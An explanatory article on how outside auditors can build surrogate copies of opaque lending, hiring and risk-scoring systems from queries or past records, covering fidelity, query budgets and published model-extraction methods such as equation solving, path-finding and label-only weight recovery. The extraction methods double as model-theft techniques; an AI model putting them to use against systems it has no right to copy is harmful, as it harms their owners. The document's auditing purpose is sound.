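# How many queries an outside auditor needs to model an AI system's decisions

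## What an outside auditor tries to copy, and how the copy is judged

Lenders, employers and courts use software to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or bail. The companies that make these systems usually keep the workings secret, and if a system learned its rule from data, the rule may not be written down at all. An audit is a systematic check of a system against criteria fixed in advance. Some auditors work for the company or under contract to it, but an outside auditor, such as a regulator, a journalist or a consumer group, can often only submit inputs and read the outputs, as a customer would. With enough outputs, the auditor can train a separate model to imitate the system and then study that model. Whether this is worth the effort depends largely on what the auditor wants to know.

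The Student Borrower Protection Center's *Educational Redlining* (2020) describes a small outside audit. The Center, an American nonprofit, used the public rate tool of Upstart, an online lender whose model uses an applicant's education. It invented a 24-year-old New Yorker with a $50,000 salary and $5,000 in savings who wanted to refinance $30,000 of student debt, then submitted repeated applications for him, changing only his college. As a graduate of New York University, he was offered a rate of 16.34% a year. When the Center listed him as a graduate of Howard, a historically black university, the rate was 21.29%, and he would have paid $3,499 more in interest and fees over five years. The audit took "dozens" of applications, according to KPBS's *Graduates Of Historically Black Colleges May Be Paying More For Loans* (2020).

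The Center obtained a single figure, the change in price when only the college changes. Each such comparison needs two applications.

It might also have wanted to know the rule, meaning which features of a college change the price. Upstart disclosed part of the rule in its reply to a letter from five US senators, saying that it groups schools, mainly by the average test scores of their incoming students. Welbeck and Kaufman (2020), both of the Center, compared this with public data that gave scores for 53 historically black colleges and found only two in the top half of the groups. An auditor could look for the same pattern by submitting the invented man's application with every college in turn, but the resulting prices would be only weak evidence of the reason behind them.

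A full copy would be a model that takes any applicant the tool accepts and returns the offer the tool would make. Nobody tried to build one here. With one, the Center could have kept asking questions after the applications ran out, including questions it had not thought of at the start. But every figure it took from the copy would have been subject to the copy's errors, and an auditor who wants one figure can often measure it directly.

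### The terms

A system's *decision policy* is the rule, written down or learned, that it uses to turn each input into a decision. A *query* is one input and the output the system returns for it, so a batch of 1,000 applications counts as 1,000 queries. The auditor's *query budget* is the maximum number of queries she can make, whether money, rate limits, a contract or the law sets that maximum. A *surrogate* is the model she builds from queries or records to imitate the system.

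Security researchers call building a surrogate from queries *model extraction* and mostly study it as theft. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formal statement. An attacker with a query budget B sends N inputs to a target model M, stores each pair (x, M(x)), and then picks, from a family of candidate models, the one whose outputs differ least from the stored outputs. An auditor follows the same steps for a different purpose.

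Neither of them can recover the exact internals of a neural network from its answers. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) points out that multiplying the weights going into a neuron by a positive number, and dividing the weights coming out of it by the same number, leaves every output of a standard network unchanged. Many different networks therefore carry out the same decision policy, and an outsider can copy at most that policy.

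### Fidelity and accuracy

*Fidelity* is how often, or how closely, the surrogate's outputs match the system's on a stated set of inputs. *Accuracy* is how often a model's outputs match the truth. For a surrogate S, a system M and inputs x with true answers y, both drawn from some distribution:

fidelity = Pr[S(x) = M(x)]

accuracy = Pr[S(x) = y]

Suppose an auditor knows which of 100 loan applicants would repay, and the lender's system decides 80 of them correctly and 20 wrongly. Surrogate A matches the system's decision for 98 applicants and differs on two that the system decided correctly, so its fidelity is 98% and its accuracy is 78%. Surrogate B corrects 15 of the system's 20 mistakes and makes 3 new ones, so its accuracy is 80 + 15 − 3 = 92%. Because it differs from the system on 18 applicants, its fidelity is only 82%. B would be better for making loan decisions, but it is poor for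 an audit because it does not reproduce 15 of the 20 mistakes the auditor is looking for.

A copy can match the original model's accuracy and still make different decisions. If each model is right about 80 of 100 applicants but they are wrong about entirely different people, they disagree about 40.

*In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) explains that the kind of surrogate someone prefers depends on their motive. A thief who wants to stop paying for a service wants accuracy, while someone looking for the system's weaknesses needs fidelity, which includes reproducing its errors. An auditor also needs fidelity.

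### Fidelity on which inputs?

A fidelity figure means little unless we know which inputs it was measured on. Jagielski and colleagues trained a small classifier on pictures of clothing and then trained copies of it, giving the copier every advantage, including the original's training pictures. The copies agreed with the original on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures. Agreement fell to 67.1% on pictures that the researchers had altered slightly to make the classifier err, and to 60.2% on random noise. Much of the disagreement came from randomness in training, which starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs learn somewhat different rules. The experiment covers one small task and copies made by training, so the percentages will not carry over to a credit model, though the pattern probably will. The researchers also found that agreement was easiest to reach on the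 most typical pictures of each class.

For a lender, the cases that matter often lie near the line between approval and refusal. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the system on 99% of applicants, and 5% of applicants fall close to that line. If all the disagreements are within that 5%, the surrogate mispredicts the system's decision for one in five borderline applicants.

An auditor cannot, in general, achieve *functional equivalence*, where the copy gives the same output as the original on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks that return zero on all but a tiny fraction of the input space, at most 1 in pᵏ, where p is the number of values each input can take and k grows with the width of the network. Finding the exceptional region takes on the order of pᵏ queries in the worst case. With 256 possible values, as for a pixel, and k = 3, that is about 17 million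 queries. They also prove that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard even for someone who has the weights of both, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. These are worst cases, and an ordinary credit model may contain no such region. Still, an auditor cannot rule out a hidden exception by sampling, and she has to say which inputs her fidelity figure covers.

The choice of inputs matters just as much when the auditor doesn't build a copy. When the Center tested a three-year loan instead of a five-year one, its NYU and Howard applicants were only $583 apart. Upstart's chief executive, Dave Girouard, objected to the whole method, telling NPR in a story carried by KPBS that "contrived applicants" were "not reflective of the real world" and that the company ran its own tests over millions of applicants. His objection has some merit. An independent monitor later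 examined Upstart's model with the company's cooperation, and the Student Borrower Protection Center (2024) reported that the monitor found no pricing disparities but did find approval disparities for Black applicants. This does not refute the Center's earlier result, because the two tests used different inputs and different versions of the model. The monitor compared groups of people using later versions, whereas the Center changed one applicant's college and kept everything else about him the same.

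### Grades of access

How much an auditor learns from each query depends on what the system returns. The table lists the kinds of response from least to most informative, using a lender as the example.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Past records only | Applications the lender has already decided, with the decisions | Any choice of inputs |
| Label-only | "Approve" or "refuse" for any applicant she makes up | A sign of how close the decision was |
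| Scores | The decision plus a number, such as a probability of default | The reason for the number |
| Explanations | The decision plus a statement of what drove it | Assurance that the statement fits the real calculation |
| White-box | The model itself, including its weights | The company's reasons for building it that way |

Records are useful because they describe real people. New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes how the city's rules call for historical data in these audits and allow made-up test data only where the historical data is insufficient. But records contain only the comparisons that happened to occur. If no two past applicants differ only in their college, the records won't include the NYU and Howard comparison. The New York rules also bar auditors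 from inferring a missing race or sex, so applicants who did not state theirs are left out of that part of the analysis.

Scores can reveal differences that labels hide. Upstart's tool returned an interest rate and a fee, which is close to score access. If it had returned only "approve" or "refuse", it would have approved both versions of the invented man, and the gap between them would have been invisible. Jagielski and colleagues list finer levels of access: a score for the chosen label only, scores for the top few labels, scores for all labels, and the raw numbers from which the model computes its scores.

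Explanations are harder to classify because the word covers such different things. One precise kind is a gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. A gradient is computed directly from the model, and earlier work that Jagielski and colleagues build on had shown, in theory, how to recover a small network from gradients. A sentence giving the reason for a refusal isn't guaranteed to reflect how the model reached its decision. The auditor can't easily produce a reliable explanation herself, either. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that explanations built from inputs and outputs alone are often unreliable.

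An auditor with white-box access can run the original model, so she has little need for a surrogate. Casper and colleagues add a category separate from the scale, "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the company's internal test results. Upstart's letter to the senators belongs in this category.

Writers on audits usually reduce all this to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but they define these terms slightly differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count the probabilities a language model assigns to its possible next words as grey-box, because they come from inside the model. But a credit score that the lender shows to every applicant is an output, so an auditor who sees it still has black-box access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026),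 developers of the most advanced AI systems decide what access outsiders get, and often allow only black-box queries.

### The bare model or the finished product

A lender's model may be only one stage of its decision policy. Eligibility rules can screen applicants out before the model evaluates them, and an underwriter can overrule it afterwards. Cen and Alur note that the New York rules do not settle whether a bias audit covers the hiring tool alone or the whole process around it.

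Companies offer the same language model both as a public chat product and through an API (application programming interface), which lets programs send inputs and receive outputs. The chat product can add moderation filters and hidden instructions that greatly change the output, and companies make many updates to either version without announcing them, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) observes. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put identical questions from nine benchmarks to both versions of seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems, five times each, in the spring of 2026. The API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. Some gaps were far wider, such as 28.4 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of whether a model sides with the user regardless of who was in the right.

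The team added publicly circulating versions of the product's hidden instructions to the API queries, but the average size of the gap only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. They could not confirm that the API and the product used exactly the same model, so a difference between models may explain part of the gap. Whatever the cause, a surrogate built from API queries is a copy of what the API returns, and an auditor would need separate evidence before treating it as a copy of the product.

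Sometimes the bare model is still the right target. When an auditor wants to know what a model could do if misused, the product's safeguards interfere with her tests. Charnock and colleagues give this as a reason why tests of the commercial version are unreliable for dangerous capabilities. From outside, the auditor cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it.

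Variation between a system's own runs limits how faithful a copy can be. In the same experiment, when Wang and colleagues repeated a question, two API runs got the same mark, right or wrong, 96.9% of the time, and two chat runs did so 94.8% of the time. Suppose the system gives its more common result with probability p. Two runs then differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The best possible copy always gives the more common result, so it misses with probability 1 − p, which is between half and all of the rate at which two runs differ. For the chat products, even the best copy would therefore mispredict the mark on between 2.6% and 5.2% of attempts.

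### Checking a finished surrogate

The auditor also needs queries to test the surrogate. She draws inputs at random from the set she cares about, leaving out any she used to build the surrogate, sends them to the system, and counts how often the surrogate's decisions differ from the system's.

If the copy agrees with the system on all n random queries, the auditor can still estimate an upper limit for the true disagreement rate, p. The chance that all n queries agree is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the largest p that still has a 5% chance of producing this result satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule, for n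 above 30, to surgeons reporting operations without a single complication.

So an auditor who sees no disagreement in 300 queries can certify a disagreement rate below 1%, and one who sees none in 3,000 can certify a rate below 0.1%. Each further tenfold reduction in that bound takes ten times as many queries. That may be easy with a lender's API, but it can be slow on a chat product. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries in any three hours to stay within the providers' limits, and at that pace 3,000 queries take 60 hours.

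Most surrogates will disagree with the system at least once in 300 queries. A single disagreement raises the upper limit on the disagreement rate from 1% to about 1.6%. A surrogate that agrees 93% of the time will show about 21 disagreements, and the auditor can then estimate its fidelity at 93%, plus or minus 3 percentage points.

The certificate limits the surrogate's average disagreement rate over all inputs, so it can be nearly worthless for a small group. Suppose 1% of applicants attended historically black colleges and the surrogate is wrong about every one of them. Its overall disagreement rate could then be only 1%, which is about the 95% limit after 300 queries with no disagreements. A random sample of 300 contains about three such applicants. Even if a surrogate matched the system on all three, the 95% limit on its disagreement rate within the group would be 63%. A sample of 3,000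 contains about 30 of them, and matching the system on all 30 would lower the limit only to about 10%.

The rule holds inside a group if n counts only the group's members. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes drug-safety specialists using it this way for patients of a given age or sex. To certify 1% for a group that makes up 1% of applicants, the auditor needs 300 queries from within that group, which takes about 30,000 queries if she has to draw at random from all applicants. She may be able to write the 300 applications herself, but she would then have certified the surrogate only for invented applicants and would still have to show that they resemble real ones.

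## Copying classifiers through paid prediction services

By 2016, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML offered machine learning as an online service. A customer uploaded data, the service trained a model on it, and users could then send inputs and receive predictions, often for a fee. Amazon charged a hundredth of a cent per prediction. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that a user could rebuild some of these models exactly from the predictions alone.

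The researchers trained the target models in their own accounts on public data, as stand-ins for real customers' confidential models, and then queried them as an outsider would.

| Service | Type of model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records, to predict income | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
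| BigML | Decision tree | German loan applicants | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | A survey on how Americans like their steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

Each copy gave the same decision as its original on every input the team tested. The two Amazon copies cost 7 and 15 cents. The query counts cover only building the copies, and an auditor would need more queries to check her copy. Certifying that it disagrees with the original on less than 1% of inputs takes at least 300 more, nearly half the number used to build the digits copy.

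### Solving for the weights

A logistic regression is one of the simplest models that produce a probability, such as the chance that a borrower defaults. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the intercept, and converts the total, z, into a probability, p:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Anyone who sees p can recover z = ln(p / (1 − p)), so each score gives one linear equation in the weights and the intercept. A model with d inputs has d weights and one intercept, so d + 1 queries are enough to find them all, as long as no equation follows from the others.

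Suppose a model has two inputs and the auditor sends three queries:

- At (0, 0) the score is 0.269, so z = ln(0.269 / 0.731) = −1. Both inputs are zero, so the intercept is −1.
- At (1, 0) the score is 0.731, so z = 1. Moving the first input from 0 to 1 raised z by 2, so its weight is 2.
- At (0, 1) the score is 0.378, so z = −0.5. The second input raised z by 0.5, so its weight is 0.5.

The auditor now has the whole rule, z = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1, and can calculate the score for any input without another query. If one of the inputs is a postcode or a college, she can see from its coefficient how much it affects the score.

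But she has assumed that the system is a logistic regression on these two inputs, which a fourth query can test. At (1, 1) her rule gives z = 1.5 and a score of 0.818, so if the system returns 0.6 instead, she has the wrong kind of model. Where Amazon's documentation had gaps, Tramèr and colleagues similarly guessed how the service prepared its inputs, built a copy on that guess, and checked whether it matched.

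Copying a model with two classes took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities were within a billionth of the originals. The number of queries didn't depend on how much data the model was trained on. A model with more classes has a separate set of weights for each class, with one weight per input plus a constant. The digits model had 64 inputs and ten classes, so it had 10 × 65 = 650 unknowns, and the team sent one query for each.

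The income model took more queries to copy because of how Amazon prepared the inputs. By default, the service divided the range of each number into bins and gave every bin its own weight. The team first had to find the edges of the bins by varying one number at a time and watching for a jump in the score. Copying a toy model with two numerical inputs took 278 queries, when three would have been enough without the bins. An auditor should expect a similar increase with a lender that puts ages and incomes into bands.

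Rounding the scores gives limited protection against copying. Amazon returned 16 significant digits, but the attack on models with several classes worked just as well with four or five decimal places, and with two or three it still did far better than an attack using labels alone. Rounding loses the most information when scores are near 0 or 1. A score that rounds to 0.999 is consistent with any z from 6.5 to 7.6, while one that rounds to 0.500 means z is within 0.002 of zero. An auditor who receives rounded scores should therefore choose inputs that score near 0.5.

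A copy takes a fixed number of queries to build, so it saves queries only if the auditor has enough questions to ask of it. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on a face-recognition model covering 40 people. Earlier researchers had reconstructed recognisable faces from the model's training data by querying it repeatedly, which took about 20,600 queries per face, or about 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr's team copied the model with 41,216 queries and ran the same reconstruction on the copy, and the faces looked the same as those from the original. Using the copy would therefore have taken more queries than querying the original for one face, about the same number for two, and fewer for three or more.

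### Finding the paths of a decision tree

Equation solving doesn't work on a decision tree, which sorts each input through a series of yes-or-no or multiple-choice splits until it reaches an end point, called a leaf. Every input that reaches a leaf gets that leaf's label and score, so the score doesn't change smoothly with the inputs and there are no weights to solve for. *Path-finding* instead uses the score to identify which leaf an input has reached, which is possible when the leaves have different scores.

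Suppose a homeowner with an income of $50,000 gets a score of 0.83. If the score is 0.41 with an income of zero and 0.92 with an income of $100,000, the tree must split on income somewhere below $50,000 and again somewhere above it. The auditor tries $25,000. If the score is 0.41, the lower split is between $25,000 and $50,000, and she tries the midpoint of that range. Ten halvings narrow a $50,000 range to about $50. She searches above $50,000 in the same way, then changes "homeowner" to "tenant", and so on through every field on the form. She then has all the conditions for reaching the leaf that gives 0.83. She also has inputs that landed in other leaves, and she repeats the process from each of those until she finds no new leaves.

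The method can fail when leaves share a label and score. If changing an applicant's income moves her to another such leaf, the auditor sees no change and misses the split. The steak-survey tree had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of label and score. After 3,652 queries, the copy matched the original on only 86.4% of random inputs.

BigML's service offered a way round this because it accepted forms with blank fields. When an input reached a split on a blank field, the service returned the prediction for that point in the tree. Tramèr and colleagues started with an empty form and filled in one field at a time until the answer changed, which told them the field used in the first split. They then worked down the tree layer by layer. This brought the cost of the loan tree down from 1,722 queries to 1,150, and it produced the complete copy of the steak tree in 4,013. (The steak tree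 appears with the same count among public trees that the team downloaded and queried on its own computers, so that figure may not come from the live service.)

A real loan application is unlikely to accept blanks, so 1,722 queries is the better estimate for an auditor. The loan tree had only 26 leaves. A 318-leaf tree for tax records took 101,057 queries to copy without blank fields and 29,609 with them. Commercial models often combine the predictions of many trees. Tramèr and colleagues did not test any of these models but suspected an attacker would get only a rough approximation.

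### When the system returns only its decision

An obvious defence is to stop returning scores. Suppose the earlier model, with weights of 2 and 0.5, returns only "approve" when the score is above 0.5 and "refuse" otherwise. The auditor's three queries now return "refuse", "approve" and "refuse", and infinitely many combinations of weights would fit those answers.

An auditor who sees only labels has to search for the line where decisions change. Between (0, 0) and (1, 0), ten halvings place the change at x₁ = 0.5, to within a thousandth. A similar search along the other input places it at x₂ = 2. On the line, z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is zero, so 0.5w₁ and 2w₂ both equal −b, and the first weight is four times the second. This takes about 20 queries, instead of the three needed with confidence scores, and she still learns less. Doubling the weights and the intercept would leave every decision unchanged,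 so she cannot work out from labels how confident the system was.

Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek published a method of this kind for two-class linear models in 2005. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, it needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as equation solving. A less exact method did better when queries were limited. The team trained a copy on some random queries, looked for inputs the copy was least certain about, sent those to the system, and trained the copy again. With 827 queries on average, the copy matched the original on over 99% of test inputs.

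Models with more than two classes took a hundred times as many queries to copy when the service returned only labels. They have several decision boundaries, and the Lowd–Meek search does not apply to them. Retraining took 26,000 queries on average to pass 99.9% agreement, compared with 260 with scores. For the digits model, it took 65,000 instead of 650. The team did not try to copy decision trees from labels alone.

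An auditor of a simple approve-or-refuse model may be able to manage the extra queries. She can learn most of the decision policy with several hundred queries, if her access allows that many, but she won't see gaps between applicants who are both approved.

### Training a copy of a neural network

A neural network passes its inputs through one or more layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and applies a simple non-linear function to it, and the final layer produces the scores. An auditor can still treat each score as an equation, but has to solve the equations by repeatedly improving a guess, and the resulting network may differ from the original. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on a network with 2,225 unknowns. With 1,112 queries, their copy agreed with the original on 94.3% of random inputs. With 11,125 queries, or five per unknown, it agreed on 99.99%. When they had only labels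 and no scores, they needed an average of 108,200 queries across their networks to reach about 98% agreement.

Jagielski and colleagues later tested this kind of learned copy on larger networks that classify photographs of house numbers and of everyday objects such as cats and lorries. The networks returned scores. The table shows how often the copies agreed with the originals on test pictures when the copier trained only on the pictures it had sent as queries, and when it also had many other pictures it had not sent.

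| Queries | House numbers, queried pictures only | House numbers, with extra pictures | Objects, queried pictures only | Objects, with extra pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 79.5% | 96.4% | 53.6% | 88.8% |
| 1,000 | 89.9% | 97.5% | 74.0% | 91.4% |
| 4,000 | 94.7% | 97.6% | 87.4% | 94.0% |

The extra pictures helped because the training method, MixMatch, predicts labels for them and trains the copy on those predictions too. For both systems, 250 queries with the extra pictures gave a better copy than 4,000 without them. But the extra pictures were each system's own training set without the labels, about 73,000 pictures of house numbers for one and 50,000 of objects for the other. The equivalent for a lender would be tens of thousands of real applications with the decisions removed. A regulator might be able to demand these, but a journalist probably could not get them.

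More queries do not remove all the disagreement. When Jagielski and colleagues gave a copy of their clothing classifier the same random starting weights and order of training data as the original, agreement rose only from 93.4% to 93.7%. The remaining randomness came from small variations in how graphics processors calculate. The limit depends on the task, and agreement reached 97.6% for house numbers, but an auditor should not expect a learned copy to match the original 100% of the time.

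An auditor can find some of the inputs on which her copy is unreliable without using more queries. If she trains two copies on the same answers with different random starting points, at least one of them is wrong about the system wherever they disagree. Two copies that disagree on 6% of loan applicants must have an average error rate of at least 3%. Agreement doesn't show that the copies are right, because both could make the same mistake.

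### Recovering the weights directly

Jagielski and colleagues also avoided the randomness of training by calculating the network's weights instead of learning them. Their method works on networks with one hidden layer, where each unit outputs its weighted sum if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. As the input moves along a straight line, the network's raw output follows straight segments, with a kink wherever a unit switches on or off.

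Take a network with a single hidden unit and the output 3 × max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1). Below the kink the output is flat. Above it, the output rises by 6 for each unit of x₁ and by 3 for each unit of x₂, so the first input's weight must be twice the second's. The full method repeats this for every unit:

1. Move along a random line and find the kinks. Between two points with a single kink, the slopes at either end show where the segments meet, and one more query confirms it.
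2. At each kink, vary the inputs one at a time and measure how the slope changes, which gives the relative sizes of that unit's weights.
3. Send further queries to find out on which side of the kink the unit is switched on.
4. Solve for the final layer as a set of linear equations.

Copying a network with 12,500 weights trained on handwritten digits took about 150,000 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on all 10,000 test images. With 100,000 weights it took about 1.2 million queries, and the copy differed on two images. Both took about 12 queries per weight. The team also combined the method with some training to correct errors, and copied a network of 400,000 weights with 99.3% agreement using about 4.8 million queries.

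This method needs no typical data, which helps an auditor who knows only what the input form looks like. But it needs the network's raw outputs to 64-bit precision, and Jagielski and colleagues say that adding noise to the outputs or withholding some of them defeats the method. An auditor would probably need the company's help to get these outputs, and a company willing to provide them might also be willing to provide the model.

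### Exact recovery from labels alone

Cryptographers have since worked on recovering the weights of deeper networks and of networks that return only a label. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces this progress. The running time of a label-only method published in 2024 grew exponentially with the size of the network. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues published a label-only method whose running time and number of queries grow only as a fixed power of the network's size.

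An attacker without raw outputs cannot measure slopes, so the newer methods use the boundary between two labels. This boundary bends wherever a unit switches on or off. The attacker finds many of these bends by searching for inputs where the label changes, works out which ones belong to the same unit, and calculates that unit's weights from them. The attacker then repeats this for the next layer.

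Carlini and colleagues tested parts of their method on trained networks with access to the networks' internals. Chen and colleagues recovered the weights of early layers from labels alone, but did not determine which side of each bend switches a unit on. Their target network classified handwritten digits and had four hidden layers of 64 units each. The first layer took about 21 million queries and the second about 1.8 billion. They recovered 26 of the 64 units in the third layer with about 4.9 billion queries.

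The first layer has 4,160 weights and intercepts, so each one took about 5,000 queries, compared with about 12 when Jagielski and colleagues had raw outputs. The networks and methods differ, so this comparison is only a rough measure of how many more queries are needed without scores. At Amazon's 2016 price, 1.8 billion queries would cost about $180,000. Amazon took a tenth of a second to answer each query, so sending them one after another would take almost six years.

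*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, September 2026) reported the first complete recovery of trained deep networks from labels alone. Earlier methods used many extra queries to find out on which side of a bend in the decision boundary a unit is switched on. Ito and colleagues need no new queries for this step, because they compare the boundary's directions on either side of bends they have already found. On a larger network, with five hidden layers of 128 units, this step gave the right answer for 506 of 510 units.

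The networks copied from start to finish were very small, with four or six hidden layers of 16 units. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 inputs. Those inputs were random numbers, so the figure does not measure how well the copies would match on ordinary pictures of digits or clothes. The method also assumes that the attacker knows how many layers and units the network has and can send any numbers at high precision. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) covers the case where the attacker does not know the layout. Limits on input precision would still be a problem, as with a form that accepts income only in whole dollars.

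It is also unclear how much harder recovery becomes as networks grow, a question Ito, Miura and Todo raised in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). One difficulty is that a unit that is always on produces no bend, so its weights have to be recovered from the next layer. For now, I don't expect label-only recovery to help an auditor of a commercial neural network. Copying a language model takes different methods.

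### Typical data and the choice of queries

Auditors who cannot recover a network's weights have to train a copy, which requires suitable inputs. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) found that having data similar to the system's training data mattered more than how the copier chose its queries. They gave the copier a random share of the training data for an image classifier with 95.5% accuracy. The copy reached 79.2% accuracy with 10% of the data and 92.1% with 50%. When the copier had half the data, adding queries from other sources raised accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. A copier with no such data could still succeed by generating artificial images, but this took 20 million queries.

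Scores also helped much less here than for logistic regression. Shafran and colleagues found that scores added about four percentage points when the copier had little data, and nothing noticeable when it had more. The auditor knows the form of a logistic regression's rule, so a few exact scores determine all of it, but an auditor can infer little from a large network's exact score for one picture about how the network treats a very different one.

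The paper illustrates the problem using a rule that separates two classes with a straight line. If the line is straight everywhere, any two points on it are enough to find it. If the line bends several times outside the region where real inputs occur, someone who doesn't know where that region is has to map every bend. This takes at least ten points in the paper's example, although only the straight part in the middle matters.

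A loan auditor, for example, may know from the form that age runs from 18 to 100 and employment from 0 to 60 years. If she fills in each field at random, she will create impossible applicants, such as 20-year-olds with 40 years of employment. This makes no difference for a logistic regression, which applies the same weights to everyone, but with a neural network she may spend much of her query budget learning how it treats these impossible applicants.

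Shafran and colleagues conclude that copying is often not worthwhile for a thief, because if he already has plenty of typical data, he can pay people to label it and train his own model. I don't think this conclusion applies to an auditor. Human labellers can tell her what a picture shows, or perhaps whether a loan looks sensible, but only the system can show her what it decides, including when it is wrong. The finding about data does apply to her, and it suggests that she should work on getting realistic inputs before she starts querying the system.

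This study and the next mainly report accuracy, but accuracy puts upper and lower limits on fidelity. When a copy and the original system give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so their accuracies cannot differ by more than the rate at which they disagree. The copy made with 10% of the data was 16.3 points less accurate than the original, so its fidelity was at most 83.7%. The original was wrong 4.5% of the time and the copy 20.8%, so both were right, and therefore agreed, at least 74.7% of the time.

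An auditor who cannot get typical data can still gain from choosing her queries well. *Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) presents a method for choosing them when the copier sees only labels and has a public collection of inputs that differs from the system's training data. The method starts by sending a random batch of these inputs and training a first copy on the answers. In each later round, it picks the inputs for which the copy's predictions are least certain, narrows these to a varied subset, and keeps those most similar to earlier inputs on which the copy matched the system worst. It then sends these to the system and trains the copy further on the answers.

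In one test, Marich copied a logistic regression that recognised handwritten digits with 90.8% accuracy, using queries from a public collection of handwritten letters. After 1,863 queries, the copy recognised digits with 74.0% accuracy. The best of five other ways of choosing queries reached 52.6% with the same number of queries. In another test, the target classified BBC news articles with 98.7% accuracy. With 1,070 queries from a different news collection, Marich produced a copy with 87.0% accuracy, compared with 76.4% for the best alternative. If the 98.7% and 87.0% figures were measured on the same articles, the copy agreed with the target on between 85.7% and 88.4% of them.

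These gains are consistent with the findings of Shafran and colleagues, whose copiers benefited little from additional queries once they had plenty of typical data. Marich and its rivals all drew on the same unsuitable collection and could make few queries, so choosing the right ones made a large difference. That choice did not make up for the poor data, however, as the digits copy still disagreed with its original on at least 16.8% of inputs, which is too many for most audits of individual decisions. An auditor who wants only one fairness figure may do better with the same number of queries if she chooses them for that purpose, because she doesn't need a copy that is accurate everywhere.

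## Copying recidivism scores and loan grades from past records

Some auditors cannot choose their own queries. Companies that sell risk scores to courts rarely let outsiders submit data on invented defendants, so an auditor may have only a file of past cases, with some facts about each person and the score the system gave.

The best-known file of this kind contains scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe (now equivant) that rates defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. The American news organisation ProPublica analysed the scores in 2016. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida, where officials use COMPAS when deciding whom to release before trial. The reporters kept the 11,757 pretrial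 cases and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They checked a sample of 400 cases and found errors in about 4%. The file does not include the defendants' answers to the COMPAS questionnaire, which covers topics such as work and drug use.

### One model of the scores and one of the outcomes

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, describe a way to audit a system from such a file:

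1. Fit a readable model to the system's scores. This is the surrogate. The team used a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, such as age or number of prior offences, and can include terms for pairs of inputs. Anyone can plot the age curve and see how much the copy adds at 20 or at 60.
2. Fit a second model of the same kind, with the same people and inputs, to what happened afterwards, such as whether police arrested the person again within two years.
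3. Subtract one set of curves from the other. Where the surrogate's age curve lies above the outcome curve, the system seems to assign more risk to people of that age than the outcomes justify. Refitting both models on different parts of the file gives a margin of error for the gap.
4. Test whether the system uses important inputs that the file lacks.

The auditor needs the second model because she can't judge from the first, the copy, whether a score is too high. If the copy adds two points for defendants under 25, those points may reflect a higher rate of reoffending. The two models also need a common scale. With Chicago's police risk score, for example, outcomes hardly changed as the score rose to 350, then rose steeply above it, so the team first transformed the score to rise in step with the outcomes.

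The fourth step compares the two models' errors. Suppose a system uses drug history, which the file lacks, and drug history also predicts re-arrest. Both models will then tend to make larger errors on the same people, so the sizes of their errors will be correlated. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the three other systems the team audited. The test can miss a missing input that raises scores without predicting re-arrest, which an auditor may especially want to find. Leaving out such an input makes only the surrogate less accurate, so the errors need not be correlated.

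Tan and colleagues tried the method on two systems whose inputs they knew. One was a simple published rule for predicting whether someone stopped by New York police had a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. The team applied the rule to 126,457 stops, and the surrogate recovered those weights and gave zero to everything else. The other was the Chicago score. The city's file had 16 inputs, and the police said they used eight of them. The surrogate gave no importance to the other eight, which included race and sex.

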